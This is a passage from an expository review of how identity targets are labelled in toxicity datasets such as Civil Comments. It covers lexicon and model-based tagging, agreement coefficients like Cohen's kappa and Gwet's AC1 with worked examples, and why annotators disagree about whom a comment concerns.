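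Kennedy and colleagues also helped annotators with unfamiliar slurs. The survey underlined words from a dictionary of slurs, and moving the mouse over one displayed the note "This word may be a slur against identity group", followed by the name of the group. Without the note, a worker who doesn't know the word might miss the target. But the note also comes close to answering the question about the target, and Kennedy and colleagues don't compare workers who saw the notes with workers who didn't.

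### Word lists and the word "black"

A word list can label millions of comments without annotators, but it matches "black" whether the word means people or paint. Klu and Sethi (2023) tried to fix this in *TIDE*. They built a lexicon of 15,123 entries covering race, nationality and ethnicity; religion; and gender and sexual orientation. It draws on sources such as United Nations population tables and glossaries from LGBTQ organisations. They tested several ways of matching the lexicon to comments in Civil Comments, treating the raters' labels as correct.

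Searching for strings of letters was by far the worst method. It produced 24,665 false tags for race, nationality and ethnicity, because it would, for example, find "indian" inside "Indiana". Matching whole words reduced this to 4,523. Klu and Sethi then added a check that the word described a person, so that "black woman" would count but "black coat" would not. Compared with the same method without the check, false tags in these categories fell from 4,079 to 2,764, but missed references rose from 32 to 586 because many sentences only imply the person.

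Klu and Sethi's best method, a model trained to recognise identity terms, had an F1 score of 91.9%, but plain whole-word matching scored 91.1%. Both scores probably overstate how well the tool handles indirect references, because Klu and Sethi counted only annotations that matched an entry in the lexicon, and they list "same-sex marriage" among the phrases it doesn't yet cover. Missing indirect references also matters more for some groups than for others, because people can refer to religion through places, clothing and holidays without naming it.

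### Does highlighting help raters or lead them?

Klu and Sethi also tested whether the tool could help people label comments faster. They took 337 comments from Civil Comments, balanced across the three identity categories, and gave each to at least five annotators from a pool of more than 1,000. The annotators were asked to find the words associated with identity and assign each to a category. One version of the task showed only the comment, another added tags from simple word matching, and a third added tags from the version of the tool that checked for a person.

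| | Comment only | Tags from word matching | Tags with the person check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 82.5 seconds | 45.5 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Judgements needed to reach a set level of agreement | 2,623 | 1,981 | 1,905 |

Showing annotators tags from word matching cut annotation time by 45%, and agreement between annotators increased. These gains don't establish that the labels got better, because annotators who simply approved the tags would also have been fast and agreed with each other. The instructions encouraged approval, since annotators who saw tags had to validate them and add any that were missing, while the others had to find every term themselves.

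Klu and Sethi measured quality by comparing the assisted labels with those of annotators who had no help. The labels made with word-matching tags had an F1 score of 87.4%. The two sets of labels are therefore similar, but the comparison can't show whether the tags improved the labels, because if they helped someone notice a term that the unassisted annotators had missed, that would count as an error. The comparison also seems small. Klu and Sethi report eight wrongly added labels and nine missed ones, and if those counts are complete, an F1 score of 87.4% implies only about 60 correct labels.

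A second experiment gives a clearer sign that tags affect judgement. Klu and Sethi had at least ten annotators rate the toxicity of each of 298 comments. Annotators who chose anything other than "not toxic" also said whether the comment was an identity attack. Some annotators saw which identity group the highlighted terms belonged to, and some also saw whether a term was neutral or derogatory. The task took 46 to 60 seconds with this information and 33 seconds without it. Showing the identity groups raised agreement on identity attacks, and adding whether terms were derogatory raised agreement on toxicity. Klu and Sethi took this as a possible sign of bias and advised caution about showing annotators such information.

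The experiment used 298 comments chosen because the tool's tags matched the existing labels exactly, so it could not show what annotators do when a tag is wrong. A direct test would add some wrong tags on purpose, such as marking "black" in "black coat" as a race, and count how many annotators remove them. If most leave them in, highlighting mainly makes people copy the tool. Without such a test, labels collected with highlighting are best treated as the tool's labels with some human corrections, which are weaker than independent human labels.

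### Looking for what raters missed

Software can also check labels after people assign them. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani used an ontology of gender, sex and sexual orientation, a structured dictionary that records how concepts relate to each other. It has 14,280 entries, including more than 200 slang terms. Because the entries form a hierarchy, a program that finds the word "gay" can infer that the text concerns sexual orientation.

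They took equal samples of Civil Comments whose raters had mostly chosen gender, sexual orientation, religion, race, disability or no identity at all. They then found which concepts were more common in the gender and sexual orientation samples than in the others. They searched for those concepts in 18,948 comments that had no gender or sexual orientation label, and identified 575 (3%) as mentioning these groups. In one, the writer called gender dysphoria, a distress that many transgender people experience, "a mental order", presumably meaning "disorder". The raters labelled the comment as about mental illness, and none of the ten connected it with LGBT people.

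The 3% is a software estimate, and some of the mentions it counts are doubtful. In one example from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, "Most liberals are white hon", the software matched "hon" as a transphobic slur, but the writer may well have meant "honey". In another, about the Congressional Black Caucus, the only matching word was "serve", which they acknowledge as a limitation. A third comment does mention gay people, and four of its ten raters said so, but it had no label because the study required at least half. The method also couldn't find references that use none of the ontology's terms, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues think the true number of missed mentions could be higher. The gender dysphoria example is the most useful part of the study, because it shows that ten careful raters can all miss a reference if none of them knows the term.

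### Language models as annotators

Models can also assign the target labels. Sachdeva and colleagues trained one on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and they suggest using such models to label new collections. On comments from that corpus not used in training, its F1 scores were between 0.7 and 0.85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion, and lower for national origin, politics, disability and age, which had fewer training examples. It missed targets more often than it added wrong ones, so an auditor who used it to form subgroups would lose some comments from every group, and probably more from the smaller ones.

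General-purpose language models need no such training, since a researcher can put the annotators' instructions into a prompt. Barbarestani and colleagues did this in 2025 with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that their paper calls ChatGPT. They compared its labels with those of three experts, who were the researchers themselves, and with a vote of five crowd annotators. The data were 39 conversation excerpts from banned Reddit forums, containing about 248 comments and titles. The task was to decide whether a comment inappropriately targeted someone, then which category the target belonged to, and then which words showed it.

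The model labelled 75% of the comments as targeting someone, compared with 55% for the majority of the experts. All three experts disagreed with the model on 37 of the comments it flagged. Several of those were harmless, including a remark about which version of a Boeing 747 was the newest. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The figures for the separate categories cover only comments that both the model and the experts labelled as targeting someone.

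| | Model and experts | Crowd vote and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the comment targets anyone | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Religion | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Race, ethnicity or nationality | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Political affiliation | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Age | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Disability | -0.02 | 0.49 |

Given how often the model and the experts each chose "targeting", a kappa of 0.40 means they gave the same answer on roughly 70% of comments. The model did well where the target usually has a name, such as sexual orientation or race, although its score for religion is based on only a handful of comments. For gender, comparing only the totals would make the agreement look almost perfect, since the model labelled 25 comments and the experts labelled 24 on average, but they were largely different comments.

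The experts found an average of about 21 comments targeting disability, while the model found one. This gap probably has more to do with the study's rule about words like "moron" than with the model's ability. Most people would read "moron" as an ordinary insult, and the model apparently did too. A newer model would still need the rule, but it might follow it better if the prompt spelled it out.

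Comparing one model with a vote of five people also favours the people, because a vote cancels out individual mistakes. When Barbarestani and colleagues compared crowd annotators with each other, the average kappa for whether a comment targeted anyone was only 0.36. Text-davinci-003 is far behind the language models of 2026, so its trouble with jokes and sarcasm is weak evidence of how current models would do. Recent studies don't always test whether language models can identify the target. *Rating the Raters*, for instance, had language models rate how hateful comments were, but relied on human labels for the target and kept only comments on which at least 75% of the annotators agreed.

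In the comparison by Barbarestani and colleagues, annotators recorded a target only when they considered the comment inappropriate, so neither people nor models labelled which groups the harmless comments mentioned. Before using a language model to build subgroups for measuring over-moderation, an auditor would have to test it on friendly and neutral comments, including those that refer to a group without naming it.

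## How agreement on targets is measured and what studies find

Researchers who collect target labels normally check how often annotators agree. They report the result as a single number, such as the kappa of 0.40 between text-davinci-003 and the experts, which is easy to misread. Even when annotators disagree equally often about the labels for two groups, the scores can be very different because one group comes up more often than the other.

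### Percent agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of comments on which two annotators gave the same answer. With more annotators, it is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer. If three of five annotators tick "Muslim" for a comment, the five form ten pairs. In three of those pairs both people ticked the box, and in one pair neither did, so agreement on this comment is 40%.

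Some answers would match even if nobody read the comments. Two annotators who each tick "Muslim" at random for 5% of comments will both tick it for 0.25% of them and both leave it empty for 90.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time. Most agreement coefficients correct for this with the same formula:

coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and a negative coefficient means it is below chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate Pe.

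Cohen's kappa (1960) compares two annotators and calculates the agreement expected by chance, Pe, from how often each one ticks the label. If they tick it for shares p1 and p2 of the comments, Pe = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2). Fleiss' kappa (1971) works for any number of annotators, as long as every comment has the same number. It pools everyone's answers, so if p is the overall share of "yes" answers to a yes-or-no question, Pe = p² + (1 − p)².

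Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no labels, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that the two differ only by a small adjustment that shrinks as the number of answers grows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two annotators, but the two can differ if one annotator applies the label more often than the other. Alpha also allows missing answers, which suits a dataset like Civil Comments, where one comment may have four raters and another ten.

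Gwet's AC1, from 2001, uses the general formula with a different chance term. For a yes-or-no label, Pe = 2p(1 − p). With more categories, Pe is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of them, divided by the number of categories minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that Pe can never exceed 0.5, which corresponds to chance agreement on half of the comments.

### Four disagreements in 100 comments

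Suppose two annotators read 100 comments from a general news site and decide whether each one refers to Muslims. Both say yes to 3 and no to 93. They disagree on the other 4, each saying yes to 2, so each says yes 5 times in total. They then read 100 comments from a discussion of a new mosque. Both say yes to 48 and no to 48. They again disagree on 4, each saying yes to 2, so each says yes 50 times in total.

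Observed agreement is 96% in both batches. In the first, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so Cohen's kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. In the second, Pe is 0.5, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.92.

| | General news site (5% yes) | Mosque discussion (50% yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |
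| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The rare label looks much less reliable than the common one when measured with kappa, but slightly more reliable when measured with AC1. Statisticians call a low kappa alongside high raw agreement the kappa paradox. Gwet attributes it to kappa's estimate of chance agreement, which he says is wrong when one answer dominates. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample, which favours AC1 when labels are rare and samples small. They also cite an objection that switching to AC1 changes what is being measured rather than fixing kappa.

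For a target label, kappa's lower score on the news site reflects a real problem. The two annotators disagreed about 4 of the 7 news-site comments that at least one of them marked yes, compared with 4 of 52 in the mosque discussion. An auditor who builds a subgroup of comments about Muslims depends on the yes answers, which are much less reliable on the news site.

AC1 can also be high when annotators ignore the text. The two annotators who tick at random for 5% of comments agree 90.5% of the time and have a kappa of 0, but their AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.90. The news-site score of 0.96 is only a little above that. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, where annotators ticked a label at random for 20% of items, AC1 averaged 0.53, while the version based on pooled answers, like Fleiss' kappa, stayed close to 0.

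Kappa can depend heavily on a few comments when a group is rare. If the annotators had both said yes to one of the disputed comments on the news site, kappa would have been 0.71 instead of 0.58. The same change in the mosque discussion would have raised it only from 0.92 to 0.94. A kappa for a rare group therefore needs a confidence interval, or at least a count of the yes answers.

Researchers often describe coefficients using a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, the scale labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. On their scale, agreement is moderate on the news site and almost perfect in the mosque discussion, although the annotators disagreed on four comments in both cases. *Some common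 statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that the scale is unsuitable for AC1 and that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared.

### The same effect in published data

The news-site example closely resembles a real result. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of AI-generated hateful images of anthropomorphic characters, two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the images, but alpha was only 0.562. Those figures imply that the annotators labelled about 5% of the images hateful.

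*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) had two trained annotators judge whether texts were relevant to particular social groups. They agreed on 93.6% of the texts for sexuality and 93.4% for skin tone, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87 for sexuality and 0.73 for skin tone. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50% for sexuality and 76% for skin tone, so the sexuality sample was close to an even mix of relevant and irrelevant texts, while the skin-tone sample was mostly one or the other.

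Three experts in a study by Barbarestani and colleagues agreed on about 79% of individual comments, with an average kappa of 0.58. The researchers then counted a conversation excerpt as targeting someone if at least one comment in it did. Raw agreement rose to about 93%, but kappa rose only to 0.63, because each expert found targeting in about 35 of the 39 excerpts, which made agreement by chance likely. Barbarestani and colleagues took the higher agreement as a sign that annotators converge when they look at a whole conversation. But two experts can agree about an excerpt while pointing to different comments in it, so the higher figure does not help an auditor who needs labels for single comments.

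It is risky to compare coefficients for rare groups across studies, because the coefficient depends on how common the label is. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who gave the wrong answer to 10% of questions. Their pooled coefficient averaged 0.63 when a label truly applied to half of the items and 0.52 when it applied to a fifth. With the same error rate, their formula gives about 0.12 for a label that applies to 2%. Real annotators rarely tick a wrong group for as many as one comment in ten, so the drop is usually smaller. A study that seeks out comments about a rare group can therefore report a higher kappa than one that samples comments at random, even if the annotators and instructions are the same.

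### When annotators choose several groups

The formulas so far compare one yes-or-no answer at a time, but annotators often choose several groups for one comment. Suppose one annotator ticks "Black" and "female" and another ticks only "female". A researcher could count this as a disagreement, but it is less serious than if the second annotator had ticked only "Muslim".

*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) introduced a measure that gives partial credit when two annotators choose overlapping sets of groups. MASI multiplies the Jaccard index, which is the number of groups both annotators chose divided by the number that either chose, by a second number. That number is 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a group the other lacks, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

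| Annotator A | Annotator B | Jaccard index | Second factor | MASI similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, female | Black, female | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black, female | Female | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, female | Female, Muslim | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black, female | Muslim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MASI does not correct for chance agreement by itself, so researchers usually subtract the MASI score from 1 to get a distance, which they use to measure disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha.

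The main alternative is to compare every box on the form, including the ones both annotators left empty. With the 24 identity options in Civil Comments, an annotator who ticks only "female" and one who ticks only "Muslim" agree on 22 of 24 boxes, or 92%, although they named different groups. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators labelled four news sentences using a list of 31 kinds of bias. Raw agreement was 91% and AC1 was 0.90, but the pooled coefficient was 0.23. Removing the 20 categories that nobody had used cut AC1 to 0.65 and left the pooled coefficient unchanged.

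An unchecked box can show that an annotator considered an identity and ruled it out. Menzner and Leidner compare this to an aircraft inspection checklist, where confirming that a defect is absent is part of the job. But on a list as long as 24 identities, it is hard to know whether an annotator ruled one out or skipped it.

A single coefficient for a whole dataset is also a poor measure of agreement on its rare groups. Menzner and Leidner show that this coefficient is an average of the labels' separate coefficients, each weighted by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the time annotators tick the label. If a dataset contained one label with the news-site figures above and another with the mosque figures, the combined coefficient would be 0.87, close to the common label's 0.92 and far from the rare one's 0.58. A label that annotators tick 0.6% of the time would have about one fortieth of the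 weight of a label they tick half the time.

### What studies of target labels report

Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, combined several toxicity datasets and had students relabel 11,498 examples. Each example has one of 24 targets, including "no target". The table lists their agreement figure and the main figures from other studies. Both the question annotators answered and the agreement coefficient vary across studies.

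| Study | What annotators judged | Annotators | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and colleagues (Measuring Hate Speech) | Whether a comment is directed at or about each category | Crowd workers, usually three or four per comment | Krippendorff's alpha | Religion 0.80, disability 0.74, sexual orientation 0.72, gender 0.71, race 0.67, national origin 0.57, age 0.34 |
| Atil and colleagues (TRuST) | Which group a text targets, if any | Six trained students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 |
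| Parent and colleagues | Identity abuse, other abuse or no abuse | Five students with a background in linguistics | Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 |
| Bokaei and colleagues (ParsHate) | Which category a hateful tweet targets | Three native Persian speakers | Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 |
| Klu and Sethi (TIDE) | Which words refer to identity, and to which category | At least five per comment | Gwet's AC1 | 0.40 without help, 0.76 with highlighted terms |
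| Barbarestani and colleagues | Whether a comment inappropriately targets anyone | Three experts; five crowd annotators | Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs | Experts 0.58, crowd 0.36 |
| *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* | Whether a text is relevant to a social category | Two trained annotators | Cohen's kappa | From 0.69 for body weight to 0.96 for ability |

The figures for Measuring Hate Speech are the most useful for an auditor because they cover each category separately. Sachdeva and colleagues report alphas from 0.6 to 0.75 in their main text, but their appendix shows a wider range, from 0.34 for age to 0.80 for religion, and gives no figure for political identity. Rarity alone doesn't explain the order, since disability is the second-rarest category in the corpus, after age, but has the second-highest alpha.

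The figures for age show why agreement is hard to compare across studies. Alpha for age is 0.34 in Measuring Hate Speech, kappa is 0.81 in ISAAC, and the experts in the study by Barbarestani and colleagues reached 0.92. Age is the rarest category in Measuring Hate Speech, while the ISAAC figures imply that about half of its sample was relevant to age. If the Measuring Hate Speech annotators had ticked age for 2% of comments, an alpha of 0.34 would mean that they agreed about 97% of the time. If they had ticked it for 20%, the same alpha would mean that they agreed about 79% of the time. Without the raw agreement or the share of yes answers, a reader cannot tell how far the low alpha reflects careless or confused labelling.

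The 0.92 has a different weakness, because each expert labelled only about four comments as targeting age. It also covers only comments that both experts in a pair had already agreed were targeting someone, as do the figures for the main identity categories in the next table.

| Category | Experts | Crowd | Comments per expert, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.92 | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| Race, ethnicity or nationality | 0.73 | 0.58 | 16.0 |
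| Sexual orientation | 0.68 | 0.56 | 32.7 |
| Disability | 0.62 | 0.56 | 20.7 |
| Political affiliation | 0.62 | 0.50 | 13.7 |
| Religion | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Gender | 0.57 | 0.42 | 24.3 |

The comparison on religion, where the crowd seems to agree more than the experts, means very little because the experts found fewer than two comments targeting religion each. The figures for sexual orientation and gender are based on more comments, and they show the experts were clearly more consistent than the crowd. All the figures probably overstate agreement for someone building subgroups from the whole dataset, because they leave out every comment where one annotator saw a target and the other saw none.

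Parent and colleagues report a kappa of 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.56. A rare category does not explain this moderate score, since the final labels are almost evenly divided between identity abuse (395) and other abuse (393). The kappa measures agreement on the kind of abuse, and they report no coefficient for agreement on which group a tweet attacked. An auditor interested in abuse of immigrants, for example, cannot tell from the kappa how consistently annotators named immigrants.

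The AC1 of 0.76 with TIDE is 89% above the 0.40 that annotators reached without highlighted terms. AC1 was 0.63 with the version of the tool that checked whether a term described a person. The percentage increase has no clear meaning because AC1 can be well above 0 for random answers. The increase of 0.36 is still large, and Klu and Sethi found similar trends in percent agreement and alpha. But some of the increase may come from annotators approving the same tags, so the 0.40 is a better measure of how much people agree when they search for identity references unaided.

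None of these figures measures agreement on the identity labels that Jigsaw collected for Civil Comments. TIDE comes closest because its annotators read comments from that dataset, but they found and classified words, while Jigsaw's raters ticked boxes for the whole comment.

### Is the target easier to agree on than toxicity?

Comparisons within single studies give mixed results on whether it is easier to decide whom a comment is about than whether it is toxic. These comparisons are the best test because the same people usually read the same texts for both questions. The target might seem easier to identify, since groups often have names and toxicity is a matter of judgement.

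Atil and colleagues found higher agreement on the target than on toxicity, with alphas of 0.66 and 0.56. For Social Bias Frames, they cite almost equal figures of 0.50 for the target group and 0.51 for toxicity. In Persian tweets, Bokaei and colleagues found lower agreement on the target category than on whether the tweet was hateful, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.60 and 0.69. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test cases for hate speech detectors in Southeast Asian languages, also reports lower agreement on whether a test case matched its intended target than on its sentiment.

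In TRuST, whether the student annotators agreed more on toxicity or on the target depends on how one measures agreement. Almost half of the examples are toxic, so two annotators who guessed each label as often as it appears in the data would agree on toxicity about 50% of the time. They would agree on the target, which has 24 options, only about 16% of the time. If the students used the labels about as often as they appear in the finished data, their alpha of 0.56 for toxicity corresponds to about 78% raw agreement, and their alpha of 0.66 for the target to about 71%. They probably gave the same answer more often for toxicity, but their agreement on the target was further above what guessing would produce.

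ParsHate annotators choose a target only for tweets they consider hateful, so a disagreement about hate can also become a disagreement about the target. The students who labelled TRuST recorded a target, or "no target", for every example before judging its toxicity. This keeps the two questions more separate, although the students rechecked the target while judging toxicity.

### What high agreement does not establish

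Annotators can agree with each other and all be wrong. James makes this point by distinguishing reliability, which is whether annotators apply a label consistently, from validity, which is whether the label records what it is supposed to. The ten raters of the Civil Comments remark about gender dysphoria agreed perfectly, but they all overlooked LGBT people.

Instructions can also produce agreement on a questionable definition. In the study by Barbarestani and colleagues, experts who had written the guidelines and discussed them over several rounds reached a kappa of 0.62 for disability. The figure measures how consistently they applied a rule under which calling someone a "moron" targets disability, not whether the rule is sound. An auditor looking for abuse of disabled people might well reject that rule. The alpha of 0.80 for religion in Measuring Hate Speech has a similar limit. Annotators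 were asked whether a comment was "directed at or about" people based on religion, so they may agree that a comment concerns religion while disagreeing about whether it is an attack.

Training makes this harder to judge because it can clear up misunderstandings but can also teach everyone the same debatable reading. The TRuST students went through three rounds of training before the main task. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share the same biases.

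Agreement on a broad category does not show that annotators agree on the specific group targeted. The published alphas for Measuring Hate Speech cover religion, race and gender, but an auditor will usually compare groups within those categories, such as Muslims with Christians or Black people with white people. Two annotators who both tick "religion" count as agreeing in the religion figure even if one then chooses Muslims and the other chooses Jews.

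Some researchers use a fixed minimum to decide whether labels are good enough. *SEAHateCheck* describes an alpha above 0.667 as a commonly accepted threshold. Race in Measuring Hate Speech barely passes by that standard, at 0.672, while national origin and age fail. But Passonneau argued in 2006 that the level of agreement needed depends on how the data will be used. A researcher who wants a rough count of comments about religion can tolerate more disagreement than an auditor whose result for one group is based on a few dozen comments.

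The final label can be good even when the coefficient is low. Kappa and alpha describe how well individual annotators agree, but most datasets combine several answers, which cancels out some individual mistakes. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average from the reliability of single ratings. For the alpha of 0.34 for age, it gives 0.61 for the average of three annotators and 0.84 for the average of ten. This assumes that annotators make independent mistakes, since averaging does not correct a mistake they all share.

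## Why annotators disagree about the target

Annotators often misidentify a target for the same reason, so averaging their answers doesn't correct the mistake. They may not have seen the conversation around the comment, may not know a coded word, or may have to choose between two categories that both fit. Researchers can fix some of these problems by changing the task. Other disagreements remain because people can reasonably read the same comment in different ways.

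### Comments without their conversation

Parent and colleagues examined the tweets that most divided their five annotators and concluded that many needed more context. One tweet congratulates a woman on "Great Gun Control!" and her steady hand, and ends with a link. Another argues that gun control doesn't stop criminals and that "they" want to disarm people. For each tweet, at least one annotator saw identity abuse, at least one saw some other abuse, and at least one saw none. The link in the first tweet may have led to a picture that explained the joke, and "they" in the second could mean liberals, politicians or someone named earlier in the thread.

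Parent and colleagues inferred that these tweets were replies because they contain "@USER", a placeholder for a username. This is plausible for the two gun control tweets, which begin with it. It is less convincing for a third tweet, about government corruption, which has the usernames at the end. People also mention others in tweets that aren't replies.

Sometimes the missing context is a headline. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) describes a Fox News reader's comment, "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", garbled Spanish for "no work, no beer". The comment appeared under a story about states restoring work requirements for people who receive food stamps. Read with the headline, what seems like an odd joke becomes an accusation that Latino immigrants abuse food stamps. Civil Comments raters saw comments in isolation, so they would have had only the Spanish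 as a clue to the target.

An earlier comment can also reverse who seems to be under attack. In an experiment reported in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), annotators labelled "You're a sick person" as hate when they saw it alone, but as counter-speech (a reply that condemns hate) when they saw the comment it answered.

It is less clear how much seeing the conversation improves agreement on the target. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, compared two rounds of annotation and reported that showing the context helped, but they studied judgements of hate speech. Barbarestani and colleagues found higher agreement for whole conversation excerpts than for single comments, but their annotators could always see the earlier comments, so the difference does not measure the effect of context.

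Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) did add context in *ModelCitizens*, although they too asked about toxicity. For each post, half the raters belonged to the group it was about. Raters judged each post alone, then with one comment before it and one after, both written by a language model. With the comments, disagreement between members and non-members fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups. Real threads might have had a different effect, since the model wrote some comments to be harmful and others to be benign.

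Annotators can disagree about whom a comment concerns even when they see it in a real thread. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) gave annotators Reddit comments in six languages, together with the original post and a chain of replies. Three people labelled whom each comment's main toxic implication was about, for example an individual or a group. On comments where all three saw such an implication, the average kappa for this question was only 0.36. It ranged from 0.03 in Turkish to 0.81 in Dutch, with 19 to 62 comments per language.

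### Indirect references and coded words

A test post in *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) begins, "I have no problem with people praying five times a day." It refers to Muslims without naming them, and an annotator who doesn't know how often observant Muslims pray could miss the reference. Another reads, "Demographic change at this pace isn't natural. Someone is choosing this." Readers who know the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations may see an attack on immigrants, and perhaps on Jewish people, whom some versions blame. Others may see a complaint about immigration policy that targets nobody.

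Some researchers ask annotators to record whether a comment names its target. In the Persian tweets labelled by Bokaei and colleagues, the kappa for whether the target was implied was 0.58, close to the 0.60 for the target category. Parent and colleagues report 0.59 for a similar label, but their final data has only 25 implicit references and 350 explicit ones. They had chosen abuse without slurs or profanity, which suggests that even abuse without such words usually names the group it attacks.

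Parent and colleagues wrote rules for the exceptions, such as counting "Illegals" as a reference to immigrants and "Brown Shirts" as a reference to the anti-fascist movement Antifa. They also note that "Communists" may target liberals, but annotators still have to decide whether a particular writer means liberals or actual communists.

The surrounding text can help annotators work out what a code word means. For *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017), researchers asked people to rate how likely it was that documents containing any of ten code words were hate speech, without telling them what the words meant. The raters agreed most on documents from extremist communities, probably because the hostility around the word revealed its meaning. Coded words may therefore be hardest to recognise in ordinary discussions, such as those under news stories, where most of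 the text is harmless.

### Categories that overlap

Annotators can interpret a comment the same way and still label it differently. Suppose two people both take the food stamp comment to be about Latino immigrants. In Measuring Hate Speech, one might choose race or ethnicity and the other national origin or citizenship. The form lets them tick both, but they may not.

Barbarestani and colleagues avoided this problem by treating race, ethnicity and nationality as one category. Their experts agreed on it more than on any other identity category except age. In Measuring Hate Speech, where race and national origin are separate, both had lower agreement scores than religion, gender or sexual orientation. Differences between the datasets' annotators and comments could also explain this contrast. Merging the categories, however, prevents an auditor from distinguishing hostility towards Mexicans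 as a nationality from hostility towards Latinos in general. Suvarna and colleagues keep the two groups separate, with 859 posts about Mexicans and 796 about Latinos.

Annotators also disagree when a comment concerns several groups but the form allows only one answer. Schouten and colleagues describe a comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey whose writer criticises President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism and doubts that God is punishing the country. The researchers had asked annotators to describe only the comment's main implication. One wrote about harm to Muslim Turks, another about bad behaviour by Erdoğan, and a third about bad behaviour by his government. The annotators later agreed that all three answers were correct. If they had each been limited to choosing one target, the data might have shown a religious group, a politician and a government as conflicting answers.

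### Politics, "other" and free-text answers

The least reliable category in the study by Barbarestani and colleagues was "other", with a kappa of 0.11 among experts and 0.26 among crowd annotators. Each crowd annotator used it for about 51 comments on average, twice as often as the experts. Low agreement is expected because people choose "other" only after rejecting every named category. A disagreement about whether a comment concerns gender or disability, for example, can also become a disagreement about "other".

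The researchers reviewed the comments that all three experts had labelled "other" and found four recurring subjects: social beliefs, body image, addiction, and social and economic status. A category for each would have given annotators clearer choices. But "social belief" would have overlapped with political affiliation, so adding a category can also create new disagreements.

Free-text answers avoid forced choices but produce inconsistent names. Parent and colleagues let annotators write in the target, and in their guidelines "snowflake" refers to "liberals or Democrats", so two people who follow the guidelines can give different answers. When a tweet named a group outright, annotators had to copy the name without interpreting it, which makes the answers consistent. However, "liberals" and "Democrats" then become separate targets, and an auditor has to decide later whether to combine them.

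Annotators also disagree about when political criticism becomes targeting. One comment said that a statement by Hillary Clinton was no "meaningless slip up". Barbarestani's experts agreed that the comment was about Clinton, but some saw inappropriate targeting while others thought the writer was discussing a public figure's conduct.

### Does it matter who the annotator is?

An annotator's background could affect whom they think a comment is about, or how harmful they think it is. Most studies measure only the effect on perceived harm. For instance, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues looked for bias in individual toxicity ratings from the Jigsaw data, but took the identity labels as given and left disagreement about them to future work.

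The best-known early study using Civil Comments has the same limit. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ and a control pool that was neither. Five raters from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments for toxicity and related qualities such as insults. The researchers chose two thirds of the comments because they seemed to mention African American or LGBTQ people.

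The differences between pools were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment an identity attack were about 10% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 6% lower than the African American pool's. But its odds of calling a comment an insult were 7% higher than the African American pool's, and those two pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. For about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of comments with equal averages. Goyal and colleagues took this as support for using specialised pools. But averages of five people's ratings vary by chance, and the study did not compare two pools recruited in the same way, so the 12% can't be attributed to identity alone.

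Suvarna and colleagues made a larger comparison, collecting 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts. Three people from the target group and three from outside it rated each post. The posts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities, each already labelled with the group it concerns. The researchers asked whether a post would be toxic to that group, so raters didn't have to identify the target.

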